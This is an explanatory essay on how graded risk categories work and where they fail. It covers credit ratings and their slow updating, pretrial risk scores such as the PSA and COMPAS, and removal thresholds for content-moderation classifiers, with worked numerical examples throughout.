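Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade companies and bonds roughly as credit scores grade consumers, but they publish letter grades and are deliberately slow to change them. S&P's grades run from AAA down through CCC, CC and C to D, which means default. Plus and minus signs mark smaller steps, called notches. Moody's uses a similar scale from Aaa to C. Grades of BBB- and above (Baa3 and above at Moody's) count as investment grade, and many funds are not allowed to buy anything lower.

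### What a letter grade means

*Understanding Moody's Corporate Bond Ratings And Rating Process* (Fons, Cantor and Mahoney, 2002) describes the agency's ratings as opinions about relative creditworthiness, with no target default rate. A company rated Ba should be safer than one rated B, but Moody's doesn't promise a particular level of safety. Among companies that held a Ba rating at the start of a given year between 1970 and 1997, the share that defaulted within five years averaged 11.5%. It ranged from 2.5% for the best starting year to 24.0% for the worst. A constant forecast of 11.5% would have been badly wrong in both of those years, but Moody's had made no such forecast.

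Outsiders can still test the ranking. The usual measure is the accuracy ratio, which is 100% if every company that defaults had a lower grade than every company that survives, and 0% if the grades are random. A high ratio shows that the grades separate risky companies from safe ones, which is close to resolution, but it doesn't measure calibration.

Agencies also rate "through the cycle", meaning they try to ignore temporary troubles and grade only a company's lasting risk. If a recession doubles a manufacturer's chance of defaulting this year but the agency's analysts expect the company to recover, its grade should stay the same. An investor who sees an unchanged grade can't tell whether the analysts judged the trouble to be temporary or failed to notice it.

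### A trigger and a partial adjustment

The agencies don't publish a rule for when a rating changes, so Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken tried to infer one. In *How rating agencies achieve rating stability* (2004), they found that the agencies' focus on the long term only partly explains why ratings are stable, and that a separate reluctance to change grades explains more.

They put numbers on this reluctance in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness* (2005). Their model predicts a company's S&P grade from six facts, including its profits, its size and the market value of its shares relative to its debts. Each quarter from 1981 to 2001, they ranked companies by the model's score and gave out as many of each grade as S&P had. The model's grades changed far more often than S&P's, so they looked for a rule that would make the two series equally stable.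 The best match had two parts:

- The rating stays where it is until the model's grade is more than 1.8 notches away.
- It then closes only part of the gap, 70% for a downgrade and 60% for an upgrade.

S&P changed 5.6% of its ratings in an average quarter. The model's grades would have changed 27% of the time without the rule, and grades from a model that predicts default within a year would have changed about 40% of the time. The figures of 1.8, 70% and 60% would be somewhat different with another model.

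The agencies deliberately set one threshold for moving a company into a grade and a stricter one for moving it back out, a practice called hysteresis. The UN publishes both thresholds for its list of poor countries, but the agencies don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to estimate them.

### Equal risk, different ratings

*Avoiding the Rating Bounce* (Löffler, 2002) gives a typical one-year default probability for each grade, such as 0.17% for BBB and 1.95% for B+. Suppose an agency applies the rule once a year to two companies, tracks each one's exact position between grades, and publishes the nearest grade. Company A is getting riskier and company B is getting safer.

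| Year | A's chance of default | Matching grade | A's rating | B's chance of default | Matching grade | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | BBB | BBB | 1.95% | B+ | B+ |
| 2 | 0.24% | BBB- | BBB | 1.01% | BB- | B+ |
| 3 | 0.36% | BB+ | BBB- | 0.58% | BB | BB- |
| 4 | 0.58% | BB | BBB- | 0.58% | BB | BB- |
| 5 | 1.01% | BB- | BB | 0.58% | BB | BB- |

In year 2, A is one notch riskier than its rating, which isn't enough to trigger a change. In year 3 the gap is two notches, so the agency closes 70% of it and moves A down by 1.4 notches, to a point slightly nearer BBB- than BB+. A's risk rises again in year 4, but the gap is now only 1.6 notches, so the rating doesn't move. In year 5 the gap reaches 2.6 notches, and A drops to BB.

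In year 4 the two companies have the same chance of default, but their ratings are three notches apart. A fund restricted to investment grade could buy A's bonds but not B's. A year later, A is riskier but still has the better rating, so the ranking is wrong too. If A's risk had stayed at 0.58% after year 4, its rating would have stayed at BBB- indefinitely, even with extra reviews, because a gap of 1.6 notches is too small to trigger a change.

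The default rate for a whole grade can hide outdated ratings. Suppose 3,000 companies are rated BB-. A thousand have a true risk of 1.01%, which matches the grade. Another thousand have improved to 0.58%, and the rest have deteriorated to 1.95%. About 35 will default within a year, or 1.2%. An auditor who compared that with the grade's typical 1.01% would find little wrong, because the ratings that are too low partly offset those that are too high.

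Moody's own records show a similar pattern. Using data from 1984 to 2001, Fons and colleagues grouped companies with the same grade by what had happened to their rating in the previous year.

| Grade | Defaulted within a year, after an upgrade | After no change | After a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba1 | 0.00% | 0.87% | 1.09% |
| Ba2 | 0.35% | 0.60% | 1.79% |
| Ba3 | 2.31% | 2.59% | 3.53% |

A company that had just fallen to Ba2 was about five times as likely to default as one that had just risen to it. The pattern is less regular in the lowest grades, where few companies had been upgraded. Checking last year's rating as well as the current one could therefore improve a forecast of default. *A Markov approach to credit rating migration* (2024) shows mathematically that this is true of all but a small class of through-the-cycle systems.

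Altman and Rijken also estimated that, compared with their one-year default model, S&P's downgrades came 0.56 years late on average and its upgrades 0.79 years late. At a one-year horizon, rating through the cycle reduced the accuracy ratio by eight percentage points. The agency's better information raised it by only two, so a simple model using public data predicted defaults better. At six years, the agency's accuracy ratio was about one point higher than the model's. The delay therefore matters much more to someone lending for a year than to someone who plans to hold a bond until it matures.

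### Why agencies wait

The main defence of slow ratings is that people have to act on them. *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor and Mann, 2006), published by Moody's, gives the example of a fund that must sell any bond that falls below investment grade. If the agency restores the rating a month later, the fund may buy the bond back, having paid for two unnecessary trades. Some loan contracts require collateral after a downgrade, and some regulators require more capital. A downgrade can also cut a company off from credit and cause the default it was meant to predict.

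Fons and colleagues write that Moody's therefore takes particular care to avoid false alarms. But Altman and Rijken found longer delays for upgrades than for downgrades. They suggest this is because analysts watch troubled companies more closely, which could outweigh the extra caution.

Löffler explains why reversals would be common even if an agency knew every company's exact risk. Small changes in risk are more frequent than large ones, so a company that crosses the boundary between two grades usually ends up just past it. From there, it has almost a 50% chance of later being back on the other side. In his simulations of an agency that always published the grade that matched each company's risk, two successive changes were more than twice as likely to go in opposite directions as in the same direction.

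An agency can limit reversals by waiting to change a rating until the company is well past the boundary. If the agency will accept no more than a 20% chance of a reversal within a year, the company has to move almost a full grade further. Waiting makes ratings much more stable but loses a lot of information. Löffler simulated companies that started in the middle of the BB grade and measured their median chance of default in the month before their first downgrade.

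| Agency's policy | Median chance of default just before a downgrade |
|---|---|
| Always publish the matching grade | 0.69% |
| Check only every six months, then publish the matching grade | 0.90% |
| Check every month, but wait until a reversal within a year is unlikely | 1.15% |

Avoiding rating reversals did more harm than ignoring companies for months at a time. Löffler recommends that agencies disclose how far past a grade boundary a company must move before its rating changes, or replace the grades with a continuous scale.

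Cantor and Mann offer the best evidence on the other side. They compared Moody's ratings of 2,820 companies from 1999 to 2005 with ratings derived largely from share prices. The market-based ratings changed 18 times for every change by Moody's and predicted defaults within a year somewhat better, with an accuracy ratio of about 85% against just over 80%. But when Cantor and Mann let the market-based ratings change only after a gap of at least five notches, they became about as stable as Moody's ratings and slightly less accurate.

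This is a good argument against replacing Moody's ratings with a smoothed market price, though the comparison came from Moody's staff, who acknowledge that a more sophisticated rule might do better. It doesn't establish how stable ratings should be. A 1998 survey cited by Altman and Rijken found that 70% of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in risk even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. But when Moody's proposed faster changes in 2002, it dropped the idea after hearing strong objections in more than 35 meetings with investors, borrowers and regulators. Investors choosing what to buy want the latest estimate, while fund managers whose mandates mention ratings want to avoid forced sales, and the same firm may employ both.

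The harm from a rating change also depends on how much institutions rely on ratings. Lecomte and Torres, at the Banque de France, found that the many downgrades of 2020 didn't significantly raise the average risk weights that determine capital requirements at the six largest French banks. Those banks mostly used their own risk models, and many of the companies they lent to had no agency rating. Stable ratings may not always be less accurate. Kiff and Kisser (2018), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, found no evidence of a trade-off between stability and accuracy in banks' internal ratings. In an earlier paper with Liliana Schumacher, however, they concluded that through-the-cycle ratings predict defaults less well and are prone to sudden large falls.

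Moody's already publishes some of the newer information in a separate label, by giving a company a negative outlook or placing it on review for a downgrade. Cantor and Mann report that companies on review for a downgrade defaulted about as often as companies rated two notches lower with stable outlooks. The separate label is a sensible compromise, because the grade that triggers forced sales doesn't change, and anyone who wants a more current estimate can use the label to adjust the grade.

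### Mortgage securities rated AAA

Slow updating can't explain the worst failure of credit ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. These securities were new and had no earlier rating to update, so the original ratings must have been too optimistic.

A mortgage security pays investors from the repayments on a large pool of home loans. The bank that assembles it divides the claims into layers, and the lower layers absorb the first losses. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 25 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that the top layer loses money is about four in a million.

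Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a national housing slump, and that each loan has a 40% chance of default in a slump and a 6.7% chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default overall, so the estimates for single loans are calibrated. But the top layer has about a 10% chance of losing money, because more than 25 loans will almost certainly default in a slump. An agency that underestimated how often loans fail together could give the top grade to a very risky security, even if it had judged every borrower correctly.

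The agencies also had warning that the loans themselves were getting worse. In a submission to US regulators, Moody's wrote that it had seen subprime mortgage securities become riskier between 2003 and 2006 and had responded, but hadn't fully captured how severe the problem could be. In January 2007 it published a report on rising defaults among the 2006 loans, and that July it made its first mass downgrades. Slow updating may partly explain the six-month gap. A faster agency could have warned existing holders sooner, but the securities would still have started with the wrong grade.

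The agencies' usual defences are weaker for mortgage securities. A through-the-cycle rating is supposed to allow for bad times, so a slump doesn't excuse a rating that assumed house prices would keep rising. The defence that ratings are only relative doesn't help much either, because S&P's president told Congress in 2011 that the agency had always aimed for one consistent scale across all types of investment. On a single scale, a AAA mortgage security should be as safe as a AAA company, and in Altman and Rijken's data no company rated A+ or higher defaulted within three years. So the ranking of mortgage securities against companies was wrong, whatever probability AAA stood for.

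Another possible explanation is a conflict of interest, because the issuer of a security pays for its rating and can take its business to another agency. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research on Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 that linked their performance to how much revenue each type of bond brought in. Commercial pressure could have made it easier to accept a model that produced overly favorable ratings, so the two explanations could both be true.

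### An opinion with the force of a rule

American regulators had long used ratings to decide which bonds a bank or fund could hold and how much capital it needed. This moved much of the judgement about risk from the buyer to the rating agency. A fund manager could meet the rule by buying a AAA security without examining the mortgages behind it, and a manager who distrusted the rating gained nothing under the rule by being more careful.

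The agencies never accepted that responsibility. In the legal notice on its 2002 paper, Moody's calls its ratings "statements of opinion and not statements of fact" and tells investors to make their own study of each security. The same paper notes that regulators use ratings to protect depositors and taxpayers. In Competition Policy International, the head of Moody's credit policy research asked whether agencies merely collect a "regulatory rent", with borrowers paying for ratings because the rules require them. He answered by pointing to the agency's published record of ranking companies accurately, which is a fair reply for company ratings but not for mortgage securities.

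In court, rating agencies argued that a rating deserves the same constitutional protection as a newspaper editorial. Courts accepted this argument in several cases about ratings published to everyone. In 2009, a federal judge in New York rejected it for ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. S&P paid about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, to settle government claims over their ratings before the financial crisis.

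The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. The act also made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had recklessly failed to investigate, and it ended an exemption that had kept agencies from being liable as experts when a bond's offering documents quoted their ratings. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Some asset-backed securities couldn't legally be sold unless the offering documents included ratings, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let issuers leave them out. As a result, the new liability had little effect.

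Supervision did increase. The SEC must examine every registered agency each year and publish a summary, and its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the latest summary as April 2026. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* also requires agencies applying for registration to supply statistics on how their ratings have performed over short, medium and long periods. Outsiders can use these figures to check the ranking, but agencies still don't have to say what default rate a grade stands for.

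Insurance rules also still use ratings, because states regulate insurance and only federal regulators were told to remove ratings from their rules. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, converts agency ratings into categories that help determine how much capital an insurer must hold. Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are now privately placed, according to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026). *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (The Royal Gazette, 2026) reports on a study that found ratings in the $1.8 trillion private-credit market were systematically too favourable.

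*NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the NAIC is adding checks on the ratings and valuations behind $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit. In September 2026, the NAIC also defended its supervision of these investments in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren. The checks matter more for private bonds than for public ones because private bonds rarely trade, so outsiders have no market price to compare with an old rating. Without the checks, an insurer might not discover that a rating was too high until the borrower missed a payment.

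## Risk categories in bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court official can release the defendant on a promise to return, order supervision, require cash bail or, in some cases, keep the defendant in jail until trial. Many courts now give the official a risk category to help with this decision. As with a letter grade from Moody's, nobody guarantees that the category stands for a particular probability, and the people who decide what follows from it usually had no part in building the tool.

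One of the main tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The foundation Arnold Ventures built it with data from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, as Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg explain in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025). It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to predict whether the person, if released, will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence.

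### One defendant's scores

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. He already has a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction that didn't lead to jail, and he missed a court date last year. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these results.

| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
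| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One earlier conviction, a misdemeanour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

The PSA converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. On the new-arrest scale, 5 or 6 points make a score of 4, and 7 or 8 points make a score of 5. If the same man had turned 23 the day before his arrest, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4. The third total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which appears at 4 points.

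The bands have some basis in evidence. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, reports that the developers merged neighbouring totals when they found no discernible difference in outcomes for the people who had them.

### The local matrix

Courts that use the PSA may not change its factors, points or conversion tables, but they decide what the scores lead to. A local committee, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police, fills in a grid that gives a recommended level of supervision for each combination of missed-court score and new-arrest score.

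When a place first adopts the PSA, the committee has to draw these lines without knowing the local failure rate for any score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges this and suggests starting with the rates from the tool's development, then adjusting the grid once local data exist.

Counties attach very different consequences to a high score. In Multnomah County, the top level of supervision is a weekly phone call and perhaps one visit a month, and judges don't use the scores to decide whom to release. One Utah county promises high-risk defendants extra court reminders, according to Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix*. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the county's matrix recommended cash bail for some defendants during a trial that began in 2017. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety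 Assessment* (2022) advises that a matrix should never include detention or money.

Many committees also override the score for certain charges. Someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and the grid alone might lead to release without conditions, so a committee can recommend more supervision whatever the score. These exceptions are sensible, but they mean two people with the same score can get different recommendations even within one county.

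### How often "high risk" defendants fail

The next table compares outcomes at each score. Stanford Law School (2019) lists the rearrest rates from the PSA's development data. The New Mexico figures cover 10,872 felony cases in two court districts, and the Multnomah figures cover about 7,000 people whose cases had closed.

| Score | New arrest, development data | New arrest, New Mexico | New arrest, Multnomah | Missed court, New Mexico | Missed court, Multnomah |
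|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 15% | 12.2% | 15.7% | 16.8% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 23% | 20.3% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 30% | 28.1% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 48% | 34.0% | 30.1% | 50.0% | 43.6% |
| 6 | 55% | 40.4% | 32.4% | 51.5% | 43.2% |

A judge who relied on the development data would think the 22-year-old, with his score of 5, had about a 50% chance of being arrested again. In Multnomah County, 30% of people with that score were arrested again. Even at a score of 6, most defendants in both recent studies were not. The only recent figure above 50% is the 51.5% who missed court in New Mexico, and 50% is within its margin of error.

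The recent rates are close to those in the development data at the bottom of the scale but well below them at the top, where the most restrictive conditions apply. People who score 5 and 6 miss court at nearly the same rate in both sets of data, so these data give a committee no reason to treat the two scores differently for missed court.

The comparison is rough. New Mexico counts any new arrest or charge, while Multnomah counts only arrests that led to a jail booking. The New Mexico study describes its sample as released defendants only, but its table records just 83% as released, so the failure rates among people who went home could be higher. Both studies also describe people whom judges were willing to release, often under supervision. As with mortgages on either side of 620, the category influenced how people were treated, which may have influenced the outcome.

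The violence flag is even further from meaning that a violent arrest is "more likely than not". In Multnomah County, 10.1% of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8% of the others. In New Mexico, the figures were 12.7% and 4.7%. Center for Effective Public Policy (2025) reports national averages of 8% for flagged defendants and 2% for the rest, so an unflagged defendant in Multnomah was nearly as likely to have a violent arrest as a flagged defendant nationally. Restricting everyone with a flag in Multnomah makes sense only if a missed violent arrest is at least about nine times as bad as a needless restriction and the restriction would have prevented the arrest.

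People without a flag accounted for about 70% of the violent rearrests in New Mexico because they outnumbered flagged people nearly seven to one. Many flooded buildings are outside the high-risk zone for the same reason. Multnomah's courts decided not to show judges the flag, and Lovins and Magnuson's results support that decision.

### COMPAS and its bands

COMPAS, a commercial tool, uses relative categories. It compares each defendant's score with those of a reference group and reports the decile, or tenth of the group, into which the score falls. Northpointe, the company that developed the tool, chose to label deciles 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

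About 30% of the reference group is "high risk" by definition, whether 5% or 60% of the group would be arrested again. A defendant's label can also change if a court compares him with a different group. The PSA does not fix the share of defendants at each score, and only about 7% of the New Mexico defendants scored 6 on either scale.

A defendant can work out his PSA score from the published tables, but not his COMPAS score, because the company behind COMPAS treats the details as proprietary. R Street (2023) could list only broad headings for the COMPAS inputs, such as criminal history, substance use, family and employment.

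Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued in *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation, that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In the accompanying analysis, ProPublica calculated false positives by counting both the medium and high bands as predictions that someone would reoffend. If it had counted only the high band, every group would have had fewer false positives and more false negatives, though no one's score would have changed. The dispute over COMPAS was therefore partly about which line between bands to use as the threshold.

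### Old data and "zombie predictions"

*Danger Ahead*, a 2018 law review article by John Logan Koepke and David Robinson, argues that a tool built from past cases can become inaccurate because courts improve. It uses the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that reflect the risks before a reform but that courts keep using afterwards.

Court reminders can lower the rate at which people in a risk category miss court without changing their scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that letters, calls and texts improve appearance rates by about 30 to 50%. This presumably means they reduce missed dates by that much, since an appearance rate of 85% can't rise by a third. If 40% of people in a category used to miss court, reminders might lower the figure to between 20% and 28%. A judge who still relied on the old rate would be far too pessimistic.

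Changes in release rules and policing have similar effects. A court that stops jailing people who can't pay bail will release a different mix of defendants from the one in the original data. If police stop arresting people for possessing small amounts of drugs, rearrest rates will fall even if nobody behaves differently. The low recent rates at scores of 5 and 6 are consistent with Koepke and Robinson's argument, although differences between places and definitions could also explain them.

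The remedy is to check the tool again, but the official advice sets only a loose schedule. It tells courts to validate the PSA before using it, or after a year if that isn't possible, and then "every few years". Bernalillo County, New Mexico, adopted the PSA in 2017, and researchers published validations in 2021 and 2024. Multnomah County adopted it in June 2023 and had its first results in January 2026.

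Elsewhere the data are too poor to test the PSA. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts used it. Severson and colleagues wanted to test it in six but had to leave out four, largely because the jail records were unreliable. Logs of who had been released were missing for at least 40% of cases, and some of the existing logs were handwritten. Together with the Bernalillo studies, their results cover three of the 12 districts.

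A county that does find a problem can change its matrix but not the points. The 2024 study in Bernalillo County found virtually no correlation there between the PSA's age factor and new arrests, although age was the most useful predictor of a new arrest in the two districts that Severson and colleagues examined. In Bernalillo, the 22-year-old would still get two points for his age, which would raise his score from 4 to 5. Arnold Ventures' ban on local changes keeps scores comparable and stops counties from tinkering with the tool, but it prevents Bernalillo from removing a factor that doesn't work there.

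New York City's pretrial agency, CJA, has shown that updates are possible. In March 2026 it replaced the reappearance rates used in its own tool, according to CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026).

### What a validation leaves out

Validation studies mostly test whether a tool ranks people correctly. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

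In Multnomah County, the AUC was 0.633 for missed court dates and 0.658 for new arrests, values that Lovins and Magnuson call acceptable. It was below 0.6 on both measures for people facing felony charges, where a wrong decision probably matters most. The AUC for the violence flag was 0.524, little better than chance.

Like the accuracy ratio for credit ratings, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and can't reveal poor calibration. The AUC would be the same whether the county told judges that the six scores meant probabilities of 1% to 6% or of 50% to 100%. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2021) explains "predictive validity" as a strong correlation between scores and outcomes, but a strong correlation can't reveal poor calibration either. California law requires counties to measure a tool's "accuracy and reliability" (quoted in Sacramento County Probation, 2022), and a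 county could arguably comply by testing only how well the tool ranks defendants.

The tool ranked people about equally well in New Mexico's two districts, with an AUC for missed court of 0.704 in one and 0.700 in the other. But 65.0% of defendants appeared in court in the first district, compared with 78.9% in the second. Scores in the first district were about half a point higher on average, which, judging by the rates in the table above, would explain only around four points of the 14-point gap. The same score therefore probably means a higher risk of missing court in the first district, a difference the AUCs don't show. A judge who moved between the districts would need to know that.

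Some studies test calibration. In a survey of validation studies, NAPSA (2024), the national association of pretrial agencies, describes one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's tool for predicting missed court dates was miscalibrated by race and sex, and a revised model largely corrected the problem.

The PSA is harder to test in this way. Lovins and Magnuson report the observed rate for each score, but there is no stated rate to compare it with.

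### Judges in Kentucky

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, when it used its own tool and had not yet adopted the PSA. The new law also made release without money bail the default for defendants in the low and moderate categories, and judges had to give a reason to depart from it.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. After allowing for different trends across the state's regions, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

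Alex Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score it is based on. She could do this because the law attached a lenient recommendation to some risk levels and not to others. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, she estimates that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by about 40% in marginal cases.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release protects the judge from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake may be on the evening news, whereas nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble. When the tool recommended release, she can point out that she followed it. In terms of the cost rule, the recommendation makes a false negative less damaging to the judge personally, so she will release people at a higher risk than before, although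 her estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Albright's results fit this account but don't prove it, since a judge might also follow a recommendation out of deference or to save time.

### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on the PSA itself comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes it as the first real-world trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official at a first hearing saw the PSA and the local matrix's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The matrix recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying.

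The final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show that officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 58% got a signature bond without the PSA and 45% with it. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%.

These decisions had no detectable effect on defendants' behavior. Defendants were arrested again in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

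Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did poorly at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail also seems to have deterred hardly anyone, since they estimate that the choice of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even an accurate high score was a weak reason for cash bail, because under the cost rule only the harm that bail would prevent counts.

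In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. They used interim data on 1,891 cases and counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it. But nobody can observe what defendants who got cash bail would have done without it.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 defendants, 20 of whom would miss court if released on a signature bond. If 15 people get a signature bond and miss court in the half without the PSA, and 12 do in the half with it, the official must have set cash bail for three more of the 20 in the half with the PSA. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing the total, because random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. They can count unnecessary cash bail in the same way.

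| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Official's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Official set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA and matrix recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Showing officials the recommendation changed who got cash bail but hardly changed how many people did, and the error rate stayed the same. The researchers also estimated that following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions than the officials made, judged by missed court dates and arrests for violent crimes, mainly because officials would have imposed cash bail too often.

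That last result reflects the matrix more than the scores. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest, so a rule that recommends cash bail for 36% must be wrong on that measure about at least roughly 31% of all defendants, however well the scores rank people. The comparison also treats an unnecessary cash bail recommendation and a missed violent crime as equally bad, while the local officials who set the cutoff may have thought the missed crime much worse.

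The early results may also reflect one judge's habits. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the 2020 analysis covers a single judge, and simulates how the estimates could change if several judges responded differently. A second randomised trial of the PSA took place in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses its data to look for ways to improve the tool.

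### Judges without a tool

Defenders of these categories usually reply that judges have always used thresholds and never had to write them down, and there is good evidence for this. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes 2001 research by Dhami and Ayton, who found that bail decisions in the United Kingdom fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions, always in the same order. It also cites work by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull showing that some judges are consistently stricter than others with comparable cases. For a defendant near a threshold, the choice of judge can matter as much as one point on a risk scale.

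Some courts used cruder categories before they had risk scores. Under the bail schedule that the same paper describes, defendants charged with a misdemeanour were released only if they could pay, and many poor people stayed in jail.

Judges may also predict badly. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases and estimated, by simulating its use, that it could have cut the jail population by up to 42% without raising the rate of missed court dates. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

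These findings conflict less with Dane County's than they appear to, because the two tools were different. Kleinberg's model was trained on local cases and produced a fine-grained score, with a threshold chosen to match the judges' results on one kind of error. Dane County used six broad bands based on data from other places, and a matrix that called for cash bail more often than its officials did. The New York results support prediction by a well-fitted model, but not any particular set of categories.

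*Man and machine* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they used helpful information that it lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

A written threshold is at least easier to criticise than a judge's private one. Anyone with Dane County's matrix and case records can count how often the matrix recommended cash bail and ask whether that was too often. Researchers have to infer a judge's threshold from hundreds of past decisions before they can show that it is wrong, and the defendant's lawyer can't do that before the hearing.

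## Removal thresholds in content moderation

Social media platforms use written thresholds too, but they rarely publish them, and software, not a judge, usually applies them. In the first half of 2025, automated systems made 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of non-advertising content in the European Union, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

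### From a score to a removal

A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Depending on the estimate, Meta's software leaves the post alone, demotes it so that fewer people see it, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Meta ranks the posts awaiting review by likelihood of a violation, severity and how fast they are spreading, so a reviewer may see a viral post about suicide before an insult that nobody has read, even if the classifier rated the insult more likely to break a rule.

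Suppose a platform receives a million posts in a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, break its rules. Its classifier is well calibrated.

| Score | Posts | Violating posts | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 3,000 | 2,910 | 97% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 3,000 | 2,640 | 88% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 3,000 | 1,950 | 65% |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| Below 0.10 | 982,000 | 700 | 0.07% |

The next table compares two thresholds for automatic removal. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of violating posts that the platform removed.

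| | Remove from 0.50 | Remove from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,500 | 450 |
| Violating posts missed | 2,500 | 4,450 |
| Precision | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Raising the threshold cuts wrongful removals by 70% and increases missed violations by 78%. Under the cost rule, 0.80 is the right threshold if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation. Accuracy hardly changes, and a platform that removed nothing would still be 99% accurate.

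Precision is an average over all posts that score above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, 7.5% of removals are wrong, but a post that scores 0.81 has a 19% chance of being harmless. Its author has a much better case for an appeal than the average user whose post is removed.

Human reviewers can improve on both columns. If software removes every post scoring 0.80 or higher and people check the 3,000 posts between 0.50 and 0.80 without making mistakes, they find another 1,950 violations and remove no additional harmless posts. Extending the review down to 0.10 would find 1,800 more violations but take 12,000 reviews instead of 3,000.

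A platform with enough staff for 3,000 reviews therefore has to start reviewing at a score of 0.50, however serious it considers each kind of error. If the number of posts doubles during an election, the same staff can review only half the posts in that range, so the platform has to raise the threshold for review. A post scoring 0.55 that a person would have checked a week earlier now stays up without review, although the model and the rules are the same.

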